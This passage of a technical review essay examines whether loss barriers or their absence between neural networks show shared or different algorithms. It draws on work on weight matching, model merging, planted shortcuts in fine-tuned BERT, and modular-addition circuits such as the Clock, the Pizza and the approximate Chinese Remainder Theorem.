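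Konda traced the computation down to individual neurons only in this network, chosen because its answers were the most typical. Twenty of its 512 second-layer neurons contain enough information to separate the two ranks almost perfectly. Three of the five most informative neurons weight the primes almost exactly as the Mestre-Nagao sum does, a known way of estimating the rank:

S = (1/log B) × sum over primes p < B of (a_p × log p / p)

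Here a_p is the unscaled number for the prime p, and the sum leaves out a few primes that are exceptional for the curve. For large B, S is close to 1/2 if the rank is 0 and close to −1/2 if the rank is 1. The other two neurons follow this pattern only loosely, and the whole network is more accurate than the sum alone. The other 49 networks may use the same sum or combine the primes in another way that also yields the L-value.

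The study is a good counterexample to the idea that a barrier between two unmatched networks means they compute different things. It doesn't test Lubana and colleagues' conjecture, which concerns only barriers that remain after accounting for symmetries. Konda attributes the barriers to these symmetries but did not reorder or rescale any neurons. The explanation is probably right, but only a matching experiment could confirm it.

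### Other causes of a barrier

Before reading a barrier as a sign of different algorithms, one would have to rule out at least four other causes:

- **Unremoved symmetry.** The networks may be copies with their neurons in a different order. Transformers can also differ by rotations, which reordering does not undo.
- **A failed search.** A suitable matching may exist that the matching method did not find.
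- **Too little width.** Kiss and colleagues still found large barriers in narrow networks after matching. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* reports that widening the networks steadily improves the merged network until it performs as well as the originals, without any reordering. Either the barriers in narrow networks have little to do with algorithms, or narrow networks learn several algorithms where wide ones learn only one.
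- **Mismatched activation scale.** Averaging imperfectly matched neurons shrinks the variation in their activity, though rescaling repairs much of the damage.

The second cause is the hardest to rule out, because a failed search for a matching that removes the barrier is only weak evidence that none exists. Even a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons has far more possible neuron orderings than the observable universe has atoms, so no search can try them all. *Git Re-Basin* therefore calls the single-basin conjecture "essentially impossible to disprove" for networks of realistic width.

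A method can avoid trying every ordering, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best one. *Git Re-Basin* proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient method for weight matching can always get within a fixed factor of the best score. The score is also only a proxy for the barrier, so an ordering with a worse score might give a lower barrier.

Failed searches have been misleading. *Git Re-Basin* could not connect networks early in training, but it notes that Benzing and colleagues did so in 2022, even for untrained networks, by using an ordering found at the end of training. *Git Re-Basin* also merged two ResNet-50 classifiers with an older method, which goes through the layers once and matches each using only the weights that feed into it. The merged network was 1.38% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 51.01% when weight matching was used. A researcher with only the older method would have reported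 an almost total barrier.

*Git Re-Basin* lists ConvNeXt, a newer image classifier, among the cases where matching fails. ConvNeXt has surprisingly few possible reorderings, so a failed search is a less convincing explanation there than it would be for an architecture with many.

### One bend in the path

Loss barriers remain between language models even after the best available matching. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, trained small GPT-2 models on five text collections and matched them with the method of Theus and colleagues, including rotations. The barriers on the straight line between matched models ranged from 0.18 to 0.45. The researchers then replaced the line with two straight segments that meet at a third network, which they trained together with the matching, and the barriers fell to between 0.01 and 0.06.

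This result makes it hard to maintain both that a barrier always means different algorithms and that no barrier always means the same one. The lines from A to C and from C to B have almost no barrier, so by the second rule all three networks share an algorithm. But the line from A to B has a barrier, so by the first rule A and B use different algorithms. Both rules could still hold if a better matching would remove the barrier between A and B, or if the small barriers on the other two lines count as real.

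Zhao and colleagues give a geometric reason why a straight line can fail where a slightly bent one succeeds. Suppose a curve of constant low loss joins two networks at distance d, and its curvature is at most κ. If κd is small, the straight line between the networks strays from the low-loss region by at most about

κd²/8

The loss on the line can then rise by at most this distance times the steepest slope of the landscape. A barrier may therefore mean only that the low-loss region curves and the two networks are far apart in it.

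### Barriers that reordering cannot remove

Some barriers are real in the sense that no reordering of neurons removes them. Whether they separate different algorithms depends on the case.

A simple example is a network that multiplies its input by three weights in turn, f(x) = w₃w₂w₁x, and has to return x unchanged. Its loss is zero whenever the product of the weights is 1, so either none of the weights is negative or exactly two are, which gives four separate regions of solutions. Any path from one region to another must take some weight through zero, where the network returns 0 for every input. Each layer has only one neuron, so reordering neurons cannot remove this barrier. All the solutions compute the same function on every possible input and differ only in the size and sign of the intermediate values, which few people would call a difference in algorithm.

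Rescaling can also put an arbitrarily high barrier between a network and its copy, and Zhao and colleagues prove that reordering the neurons of the rescaled layer does not always help. If the copy has all the layer's input weights multiplied by the same large number, every neuron has the same mismatch, so shuffling them can't fix it. (The proof excludes the special case in which some ordering makes the outputs cancel.)

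These networks again differ only in their weights. Undoing the rescaling removes the barrier, so the example does not contradict Lubana and colleagues' conjecture, which allows for all the symmetries of the architecture. But it shows that reordering alone, the only symmetry their experiments accounted for, does not always remove the barrier. This problem may be rare in trained networks. Zhao and colleagues prove that the barrier between rescaled copies is bounded if the weights are, and they suggest that SGD reaches only a small part of the set of minima.

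*Git Re-Basin* includes a less clear case, two hand-built classifiers that check the same two conditions in opposite orders. Outside the square that the training points come from, they always choose the same class but can give different scores. At (3, 0), for example, one returns −1 and the other −3. They implement one rule if only the classification matters, but two algorithms if the sequence of steps matters.

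### Solutions chosen by the optimiser

Zhang and colleagues found a case in which a real loss barrier separates networks that compute differently, and the choice of optimiser determines which one training can reach. AdamW, the standard optimiser for large language models, adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Muon, introduced in 2024, treats each weight matrix as a whole. Both also use weight decay, which limits the solutions they can converge to. AdamW limits the size of the largest weight, and Muon limits how much a weight matrix can stretch its input. Stronger weight decay tightens both limits.

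Their proof uses a family of training sets for networks with two relu neurons. A small member of the family has four training examples, in two pairs of opposite points, and the correct answer is always 1. Apart from relabelling and rescaling the neurons, exactly two networks fit it:

| Input | Network using both inputs | Network using the first input |
|---|---|---|
| (5/6, 1/6) and its opposite | 1 | 1 |
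| (−5/6, 11/6) and its opposite | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1), not in the training data | 0 | 1.2 |

The first network computes |x₁ + x₂| with neurons whose input weights are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The second computes 1.2|x₁| with input weights (1.2, 0) and (−1.2, 0). All output weights are 1. AdamW's limit favours the first network because its largest weight is smaller (1 against 1.2), while Muon's limit favours the second because its weight vectors are shorter (1.2 against about 1.41). With suitable amounts of weight decay, each optimiser's limit excludes the network that the other favours.

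No path joins the two networks without a rise in loss:

1. A relu neuron can respond to a point or to its opposite, but not to both. With two neurons and four examples, each neuron must respond to exactly one point from each pair.
2. The two solutions divide the pairs differently, so somewhere on the path a neuron must switch from one point of a pair to the other.
3. At the moment of the switch, that neuron responds to neither point, and the other neuron can cover only one of them.
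4. The network therefore returns 0 for an example whose correct answer is 1. With the loss defined as half the sum of squared errors, it must reach at least 1/2.

In this example, the barrier does accompany a difference in mechanism. Changing x₂ affects the first network's output but never the second's, so the two networks are dissimilar in Lubana and colleagues' sense, and the example fits their conjecture. Both networks still use the same general method, since each takes the absolute value of a weighted sum. The theorem describes what the optimisers' limits allow, but does not guarantee that training reaches zero loss.

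The barrier disappears if both networks have two spare neurons, which leave room to gradually introduce one solution while removing the other. The two functions still differ as much as before, so the barrier depended on the networks' width as well as on the difference between the solutions.

Zhang and colleagues found no comparable barrier between larger models. They connected a GPT-2 model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon by a path with one bend, and the loss at the seven points they report stayed between 3.48 and 3.55. In similar experiments with smaller models, they tested the networks along the path on a text dataset that neither end had trained on, and some had a lower loss than the weighted average of the two ends.

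## Straight low-loss paths between networks that may compute differently

People also infer that two networks with no barrier between them must compute the same way. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) credits Lubana and colleagues with verifying that mechanistically dissimilar networks cannot be linearly connected, but Lubana and colleagues leave that claim open. The inference fails even for models much simpler than neural networks.

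### Two regressions that use different inputs

Suppose a linear regression predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₁, x₂ and y are equal in every training example. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit the data exactly, as does every mixture (1 − λ, λ), so the loss is zero along the straight line between them. But the first model uses only x₁ and the second uses only x₂, so on the new input (3, 1) they predict 3 and 1.

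Lubana and colleagues' matrix example works the same way, because mixing the weights of two linear models mixes their predictions. Straight paths between linear models that fit almost as well as the best one also keep the loss low. According to *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), such models fill an ellipsoid in ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) notes that they also form a convex set in logistic regression, the standard linear model for classification. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) studies how much near-best models differ in their reliance on a given input. There would be no reason to study this if models without a barrier between them had to use their inputs in the same way.

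### Two rules in four neurons

Mixing the weights of two neural networks doesn't generally mix their outputs, because each layer's weights multiply the output of the layer before. It can approximately mix them if the networks use different neurons.

Suppose two networks, A and B, each have two inputs, four hidden relu neurons and no biases (constants added to a neuron's input). A positive output means yes. In the training data, x₁ and x₂ always have the same sign, and the correct label is yes if both are positive. Network A uses only the first two neurons and computes relu(x₁) − relu(−x₁), which equals x₁. Network B uses only the last two and computes x₂ in the same way. All their other weights are zero.

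Halfway between A and B, every weight is half its original size. A's two neurons are half as active as before, and halving their output weights then reduces their contribution to a quarter. The same happens to B's neurons, so the output is

(f_A + f_B)/4 = (x₁ + x₂)/4

| Input | Network A | Network B | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4), as in training | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| (−4, −4), as in training | −4 | −4 | −2 |
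| (4, −2), new | 4 | −2 | 0.5 |
| (2, −4), new | 2 | −4 | −0.5 |

Every point on the line gives the right answer on all the training data. The midpoint has a higher loss than the endpoints because the usual loss for classifiers is lower when a correct answer is more confident. A score of 4 for the right answer has a loss of 0.018, while a score of 2 has a loss of 0.127. Doubling the midpoint's output removes the difference.

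A and B follow unrelated rules, and on new inputs the midpoint network gives the answer of whichever has the stronger score. But the loss along the path would be just as low if the last two neurons held a copy of A. The low loss shows that the two circuits don't interfere with each other, which can be true whether they are the same or different.

### Wide networks without reordering

Yao and colleagues describe the usual view that straight low-loss paths typically require either shared early training or reordered neurons. Even with reordering, *Git Re-Basin* needed ResNet-20 networks 32 times the standard width. In October 2025, Akira Ito and colleagues reported in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* that enough width makes reordering almost unnecessary.

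They trained pairs of networks from different seeds and averaged each pair's weights without changing them first. The table compares each pair's midpoint with the original networks, with and without weight matching, and gives accuracy barriers in percentage points.

| Network and data | Width | Accuracy barrier, unmatched | Accuracy barrier, matched | Loss barrier, unmatched | Loss barrier, matched |
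|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 16× | 0.52 | −0.03 | 0.013 | −0.003 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 16× | 2.47 | 4.93 | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.31 | 7.00 | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.69 | 5.14 | 0.087 | 0.173 |

Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing. The table covers only the midpoint, so values can be negative. Matching increased the average barrier in three of the four cases, though results varied a lot between pairs. Randomly shuffling the neurons before averaging did little harm, so a wide network seems to have an almost barrier-free straight path to its partner in nearly any neuron order.

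The loss figures depend on temperature calibration, which divides all of a network's class scores by one constant. The researchers fitted the constant on a fifth of the test data and measured the loss on the rest. Without calibration, the midpoint's loss stayed above that of the original networks even at large widths, so a loss barrier remains by the strict definition. Large width does remove the barrier in accuracy, which calibration can't affect because it never changes which class has the highest score. For VGG-11 and ResNet-20, the researchers also recomputed the batch normalisation statistics, as in *REPAIR*.

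### Why the averaged network still works

The proposed explanation, layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity, extends the four-neuron example to deep networks. For the mixture (1 − λ)A + λB, it says that

output of layer ℓ = (1 − λ)^ℓ × (output of layer ℓ in A) + λ^ℓ × (output of layer ℓ in B)

The exponent appears because a signal leaving layer ℓ has passed through ℓ layers of shrunken weights. In the last layer, the mixture adds the two networks' scores, much like an ensemble, which runs both networks separately and combines their answers. With four layers, the scores at the midpoint are an eighth of the two networks' average, so they need rescaling. The balance between the networks also shifts quickly along the line. A quarter of the way from A to B, A has about 99% of the weight in the mixture.

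In wide networks, the midpoint's scores pointed in almost the same direction as the sum of the two networks' scores. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* proves that the formula holds for networks without biases under two conditions:

- **Weak additivity.** Applying relu to a mixture of the two networks' inputs to a layer of neurons gives the same mixture of their separate relu outputs. This fails if a neuron receives 1 in one network and −1 in the other, because the average is 0 but the average of the relu outputs is 0.5. It holds if at least one of the two inputs is zero.
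- **Reciprocal orthogonality.** Each network's weights give zero when applied to the other network's activity.

The second condition removes the cross terms. If W_A and W_B are the weights of a layer and a_A and a_B the activity that reaches it, the midpoint computes

(W_A + W_B)/2 × (a_A + a_B)/2 = (W_A a_A + W_B b + W_A a_B + W_B a_A)/4, with b = a_B

and the last two terms vanish. In the four-neuron example, they vanish because A's output weights are zero for B's neurons and vice versa.

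Both conditions are easier to meet when the weight matrices have low rank, meaning that their outputs span few independent directions. In the widened networks, most neurons were nearly inactive on all inputs, so the active neurons of the two networks seldom coincided, and the overlap shrank as width increased.

The result depends on weight decay, which encourages low rank. Most of the experiments used a weight decay of 0.003. With 0.0001, large barriers appeared between the VGG-11 networks and between the ResNet-20 networks, and both conditions failed. The result also depends on the optimiser. With Sophia, which also uses the curvature of the loss, clear barriers remained everywhere except on MNIST, although the researchers had not retuned the training settings for it.

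Tolerance of almost any weight change doesn't seem to explain the low-loss paths between wide networks. Moving a wide network in a random direction, as far as the distance to its partner, hardly affected its accuracy, but it also left the network's internal activity nearly unchanged. The activity of two trained networks was not as similar. Tolerance also doesn't explain why the scores at the midpoint shrink so much that they need calibration.

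### Layers that can stand in for each other

Zhou and colleagues had explained straight low-loss paths differently. They examined networks that shared the first few epochs of training and then separated, as well as independently trained networks after neuron matching. In both cases, nearly every layer of the mixed network gave about the same output as a plain mixture of the two original layers:

c × (output of layer ℓ) = (1 − λ) × (output of layer ℓ in A) + λ × (output of layer ℓ in B)

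Here c is a scaling factor, usually close to 1. This property is called layerwise linear feature connectivity. The two original networks' layer outputs differed noticeably, so the result was not just due to mixing identical networks.

This explanation also needs weak additivity, but its other condition is commutativity:

W_A a_A + W_B a_B = W_A a_B + W_B a_A

It means the two networks can swap the activations entering a layer without changing the sum of the results. Equivalently, (W_A − W_B)(a_A − a_B) = 0. Weight matching makes the first factor small and activation matching makes the second small, which helps explain why both methods lower barriers.

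Commutativity and reciprocal orthogonality are incompatible in practice. Under reciprocal orthogonality, the right-hand side of the commutativity equation is zero, so the two networks' own signals on the left would have to cancel. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* confirms that commutativity fails in unmatched wide networks in every layer except the first. A straight low-loss path can therefore arise either because the two networks' layers are nearly interchangeable or because each network's weights produce almost no output from the other's activations.

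Interchangeable layers are better evidence of a shared computation. Zhou and colleagues also found that they could stitch such networks together without training an extra layer to connect the halves. But low error along the path doesn't require the layers to be interchangeable. They prove that if each network is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs and the formula holds in the last layer, the mixture is wrong on at most 2ε. This is because when both networks give the right class their highest score, any mixture of their scores does too. The proof would also apply to two networks that share only their right answers.

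### Reordering neurons to keep two networks apart

Three of the same four researchers turned this explanation into a merging method in November 2026. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, reorder neurons to reduce interference instead of increasing similarity. For each hidden layer, they look for the ordering P of B's neurons that minimises the average over training images of

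‖W_A P a_B‖² + ‖W_B P⁻¹ a_A‖²

where a is the layer's activity and W the next layer's weights. The two terms measure how strongly each network's weights respond to the other's activity. Each layer is a separate problem, unlike in weight matching, but the method still finds only an approximate solution. The table shows test accuracy at the midpoint.

| Network and data | Original networks | No reordering | Reordered for similarity | Reordered to avoid interference |
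|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 97.6% | 93.4% | 97.6% | 97.1% |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 87.9% | 72.5% | 82.9% | 85.1% |
| VGG-11, standard width, CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 60.9% | 80.4% | 87.0% |
| ResNet-20, 16× width, CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 92.0% |
| VGG-11, 2× width, CIFAR-100 | 65.6% | 37.9% | 54.2% | 64.6% |
| ResNet-20, 32× width, CIFAR-100 | 74.5% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 73.2% |

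For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, midpoint accuracy ranged from 61% to 87% depending on the method, even though every method used the same pairs of networks. On MNIST, the same networks could be merged almost without loss either by aligning their similar neurons or by keeping their computations separate. A low barrier therefore doesn't show which kind of merge produced it, let alone whether the networks share an algorithm.

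### Merging networks that are known to differ

Ito and colleagues also merged networks that could not have been computing the same function. They trained one network on five CIFAR-10 classes and another on the remaining five, so the first of the five outputs meant "plane" in one network and "dog" in the other. After reordering, they added the two networks' weights instead of averaging them, which avoids the shrinking scores. (In a relu network without biases, the sum and the average always predict the same class.) The merged ResNet-20 was 83.3% accurate on the combined test set, compared with 79.5% for an ensemble of the two networks.

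Here one network clearly contains two different functions side by side. The two original networks aren't a barrier-free pair in the usual sense, because neither can do the whole combined task.

*Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori, 2025) proves that adding two networks' weights can work without reordering neurons if the networks' tasks have very different inputs. Gradient descent changes the first layer only in the directions of the training inputs, and weight decay gradually removes the random starting weights, so a network trained on one task barely responds to inputs from the other. For one hidden layer, the upper bound on the remaining interference approaches ε/d, where ε is the largest overlap between inputs from the two tasks and d is the strength of weight decay. With d = 0.0001, as in the paper's main experiments, an overlap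 of 0.01 gives a bound of 100, so the guarantee is useful only when the inputs hardly overlap. When both networks had learned the same task, their sum performed poorly.

Planted shortcuts provide a more direct test of whether the absence of a loss barrier implies a shared mechanism. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) fine-tuned copies of BERT to judge whether film reviews were positive. They inserted special tokens into some training reviews to give away the label. The label depended on the order of two tokens for one network, and on which token appeared with a third "context" token for another. They trained each network until it was more than 95% accurate on its own shortcut.

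On the straight line between these two networks, accuracy on the original task did not drop and was sometimes higher than at either end. The network midway between them, however, followed neither shortcut. The two end networks are mechanistically dissimilar in Lubana and colleagues' sense, because reversing the order of the tokens affects only one of the shortcuts. They are therefore a counterexample to the inference, at least when the barrier is measured in accuracy. They probably share most of their method for judging reviews, because both started from the same copy of BERT.

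Zaman and colleagues averaged the weights of two networks that had one shortcut in common and one each of their own. The network at this midpoint kept the common shortcut, with a small drop in accuracy, but mostly lost the other two. They also estimated which weights mattered for each skill, and found that shared skills tended to depend on similar weights in both networks and unshared skills on different ones. Averaging would then weaken an unshared shortcut while leaving the common skills largely intact.

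### Telling one computation from two

Neither study of unmatched or interference-avoiding merging tested whether networks trained on the same data used different algorithms. Those networks differed only in random seed and may have learned the same features in different neurons.

Comparing networks' answers gives some evidence about whether they compute differently, but not enough to settle it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports an experiment on several networks that shared their early training and then trained separately. Mixtures of the finished networks had lower loss than the networks themselves, yet the share of training examples that all of them classified correctly was well below their average accuracy. The thesis concludes that the networks are not similar functions. But this measure exaggerates the difference because it falls as more networks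 are included. Ten networks that are each 95% accurate and make independent mistakes would all be right on only about 60% of examples, even if they used the same method.

An ensemble can also behave differently from both of its members. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) averaged the weights of a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version, and the resulting network correctly classified many unfamiliar inputs that both had got wrong. To see how averaging can correct shared errors, suppose one network gives the right class a score of 0.4, wrong class A 0.5 and wrong class B 0.1, while the other gives the right class 0.4, A 0.1 and B 0.5. Averaging the scores gives the right class 0.4 and each wrong class 0.3, so the right class now scores highest. The study found that the two networks used different sets of features.

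A more informative experiment would identify the neurons that A depends on and disable them in the averaged network. The network should lose most of its ability if A and B share one computation, but still give B's answers if their computations use different neurons. In the four-neuron example, disabling the first two neurons leaves x₂/4, which is still right on all the training data, whereas it would leave nothing if B were identical to A, neuron for neuron.

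This would show whether the averaged network contains one computation or two, but two computations could still be copies of the same algorithm. Researchers would also have to test the original networks separately on inputs where plausible rules disagree, as Zaman and colleagues did with their shortcuts. Different answers would show that the networks compute differently, though networks with different algorithms could still give the same answers. Researchers could also reorder the neurons to make the networks more similar, then check whether layers can be swapped between them.

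Research on circuits offers a way to measure how much two computations share. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looked for a single circuit on a mixture of arithmetic and another task. This joint circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on both tasks, even though the circuit found for each task alone worked poorly on the other. Of the joint circuit's connections, 28% were also in both separate circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the other task's circuit, and 2% in neither. The same count on an averaged network could show how many of its connections serve A's computation, B's or both.

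## Do networks trained on modular addition learn different algorithms?

Researchers know more about what separately trained networks compute for modular addition than for any other task. The networks are small, and a computer can check every possible input. Even so, researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether these networks all learn the same algorithm.

### Adding numbers as angles

One way to add two numbers modulo n is to place the numbers 0 to n − 1 evenly around a circle, with a at the angle 2πa/n, and add the angles of the two numbers. Sums above n − 1 wrap around the circle. This also works at a higher frequency f, where consecutive numbers are f/n of a turn apart instead of 1/n.

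The grokking network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered does this in three steps:

1. For each of a few frequencies f, it represents a and b by the cosines and sines of 2πfa/n and 2πfb/n.
2. It multiplies these values to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. It gives every possible answer c a score, or logit. Apart from a weight for each frequency, this is

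logit(c) = sum over f of cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

Every cosine in the sum equals 1 when c is the right answer. With a single frequency, the closest wrong answers score almost as well. For n = 59 and f = 1, the right answer's neighbours score 0.994. With the frequencies 3, 15 and 17 together, the right answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer scores 1.94, because a number close to the right answer on one circle is usually far from it on another. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes this as majority voting among frequencies, and finds that weight decay removes the frequencies that the final solution doesn't need.

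For n = 113, a weighted sum of this form with five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Replacing the logits with this sum lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis with other moduli, other amounts of training data and two-layer networks. All the networks that generalised after training with weight decay used some version of the method. Grokking seems to make little difference to what networks learn. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reports that networks that generalise after a delay learn the same waves as networks that improve steadily, although they encode them differently.

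### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock and described a second one, the Pizza. Both begin by placing a and b on circles. The Clock multiplies the coordinates to get a point at the combined angle, which is always at distance 1 from the centre. The Pizza only adds the two vectors, which gives

2cos(πf(a − b)/n) × ( cos(πf(a + b)/n), sin(πf(a + b)/n) )

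The direction of this vector depends on a + b, as it should, but its length depends on a − b. The table shows three sums modulo 59 with the same answer, 4, at frequency 1. (Zhong and colleagues use the midpoint of the two vectors instead of their sum, so their lengths are half of these.)

| a and b | Difference | Clock: direction | Clock: length | Pizza: direction | Pizza: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
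| 1 and 3 | 2 | 4/59 of a turn | 1 | 2/59 of a turn | 1.99 |
| 30 and 33 | 3 | 4/59 of a turn | 1 | 31.5/59 of a turn | 1.97 |
| 17 and 46 | 29 | 4/59 of a turn | 1 | 31.5/59 of a turn | 0.05 |

The Pizza directions 2/59 and 31.5/59 are half a turn apart, so all three vectors lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the region closest to that line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza. Doubling the direction gives 4/59 of a turn in all three cases. A network can approximate this doubling with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| never differs from cos 2t by more than 0.17. Two relu neurons can compute an absolute value, |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x), so the Pizza doesn't need the multiplication that the Clock requires.

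The weak point of the Pizza is a pair on nearly opposite sides of the circle, such as 17 and 46. Their vectors almost cancel, and what remains is too short to give a reliable direction. Other frequencies make up for this. At frequency 17, the same pair gives a vector of length 0.87. The logits still carry a trace of the problem:

Pizza logit(c) = sum over f of |cos(πf(a − b)/n)| × cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

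### Testing which method a network uses

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 59. One had ordinary trainable attention. In the other, attention was constant, so it could only pass on a sum of the two inputs. They used two main measures:

- **Gradient symmetricity** compares how a logit responds to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. If the network uses only the sum of the two vectors, the responses are identical and the measure is 100%. In the Clock, the effect of changing one number depends on the other, so the responses differ.
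- **Distance irrelevance** takes the logits of the correct answers and divides their average spread among pairs with the same a − b by their spread over all pairs. It is low if a − b accounts for most of the variation, as in the Pizza.

| Measure | Constant attention | Trainable attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

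Removing all but one circle from the constant-attention network lowered its accuracy to 32.8%, and the network failed on every pair with certain differences, as the Pizza formula predicts. That formula explained 99% of the variance in the remaining logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

To find out what determines which method a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks, each with a fixed mixture of constant and trainable attention. Networks with little trainable attention learned the Pizza and those with a lot learned the Clock, with a sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed more trainable attention to learn the Clock. Some networks near the transition may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

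This is weaker evidence for different algorithms in different minima than it first appears. The mixture is part of the architecture, and changing it changes the output of a given set of weights, so most of the Clocks and Pizzas are minima of different loss landscapes. The comparison also leaves out most of the networks, because only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones, arranged the numbers in clean circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. If separately trained networks do use very different algorithms for this task, the differences are most likely to be found among these other networks.

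### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks use one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact Chinese remainder theorem reconstructs a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. Each list is a coset, which here means a set of numbers that differ by multiples of 7 (in the first list) or 13 (in the second). A network could add modulo 91 by working out both remainders of the sum and finding the number below 91 that has them.

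A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors, so this can't work exactly. McCracken and colleagues replace each coset with an approximate coset, a set of numbers that lie close together on a neuron's circle. At frequency 17, for example, adding 7 moves a number by 119/59 of a turn, which is two full turns plus 1/59 of a turn. The numbers 0, 7, 14 and 21 are neighbours on this circle, and a neuron of this frequency may respond to all of them. Each frequency narrows down the answer differently, and the output layer selects the number consistent with all of them.

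How many frequencies does this take? McCracken and colleagues assume that the logits follow the Fourier formula and that the m frequencies are random. They prove that, with probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every other by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a 90% chance and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for n = 59 and eight for n = 59² = 3,481. The number needed grows only logarithmically with n, and the number of factors the exact theorem could use also grows at most logarithmically. In networks trained with moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies learned closely followed a logarithmic curve.

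One study examined fully connected networks and transformers with constant or trainable attention, all with one to four layers. The input to nearly every first-layer neuron was the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b, both of the same frequency. Over a wide range of training settings, the networks still got every test answer right when their neurons were replaced with fitted waves. When the modulus was 66, which has several factors, all the architectures tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets.

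The study shows convincingly that these networks share a structure, but the name suggests more than the study proves. A ReLU neuron whose input is a single wave responds to one arc of its circle, and the numbers on an arc form an approximate coset by definition. So the claim about cosets adds little to the finding that neurons are tuned to single frequencies. McCracken and colleagues also acknowledge that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the same features. At this level of description, the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm in the sense that ascending and descending sorts are.

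Fully connected networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding are an exception that the theory doesn't explain. They learn all of the roughly n/2 possible frequencies, but adding a layer or an embedding reduces the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why, or whether the two kinds of network learn something significantly different.

### Discs and tori

Most of the same team then made a stronger claim in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They argue that Zhong and colleagues' two architectures use the same circuit, because both learn the Pizza, including the one that was supposed to learn the Clock.

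The argument starts from the form of a first-layer neuron's input:

cos(2πfa/n + φ₁) + cos(2πfb/n + φ₂)

The phases φ₁ and φ₂ set where each wave peaks. If the two phases are equal in every neuron of a given frequency, the inputs to all these neurons depend on only two numbers, the coordinates of the Pizza vector. These vectors fill a disc when plotted for every a and b. If the phases are unrelated, the inputs depend on four numbers (the coordinates of a and of b), and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The Clock would produce a circle, but no sum of such waves can form one.

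Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured the phases in four designs: the two transformers and two fully connected networks, one that adds the vectors for a and b at the start and one that places them side by side. They trained 703 networks of each design according to the paper's appendix, but 703 in total according to the main text. In both transformers, most neurons responded most strongly when a and b were about equal, so each of these neurons had nearly matching phases for a and b. The neurons of the side-by-side networks did not show this pattern. On a scale where identical distributions score 0, the two transformers differed by 0.02 to 0.03, and each differed from the side-by-side design by 0.17 to 0.21.

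Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also counted the holes in the shapes that the neurons' inputs form, using 100 seeds for each design and depth. The first layer was usually a disc in three designs and a torus in the side-by-side one. The most direct evidence comes from a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. For the frequency examined, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the first layer's inputs, and the points formed a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

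Zhong and colleagues do not seem to have published a rebuttal, but the paper's appendix gives some reasons for caution. In the transformer with trainable attention, some neurons also receive a wave in a + b, which is what the Clock's multiplication would produce. The two transformers still differ clearly in gradient symmetricity, by 0.78 on the same kind of scale, although some individual networks overlap. So trainable attention does change the computation, though less than the names Clock and Pizza suggest. The theorem can't settle the matter, because it assumes a form of neuron that rules out the Clock.

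The two sides also use different criteria. Zhong and colleagues define the Pizza by its output pattern, the factor that depends on a − b, rather than by the circuit that produces it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues use the input to the first layer of neurons. The choice matters for the side-by-side networks, whose outputs look like those of a Clock, with low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, but whose first layer forms a torus. One can describe all four designs as turning a torus into a circle, with the disc as a flattened torus on the way. That is a good reason to count them as variants of one method, but such variants can still have different intermediate steps.

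### Two explanations of the same permutation networks

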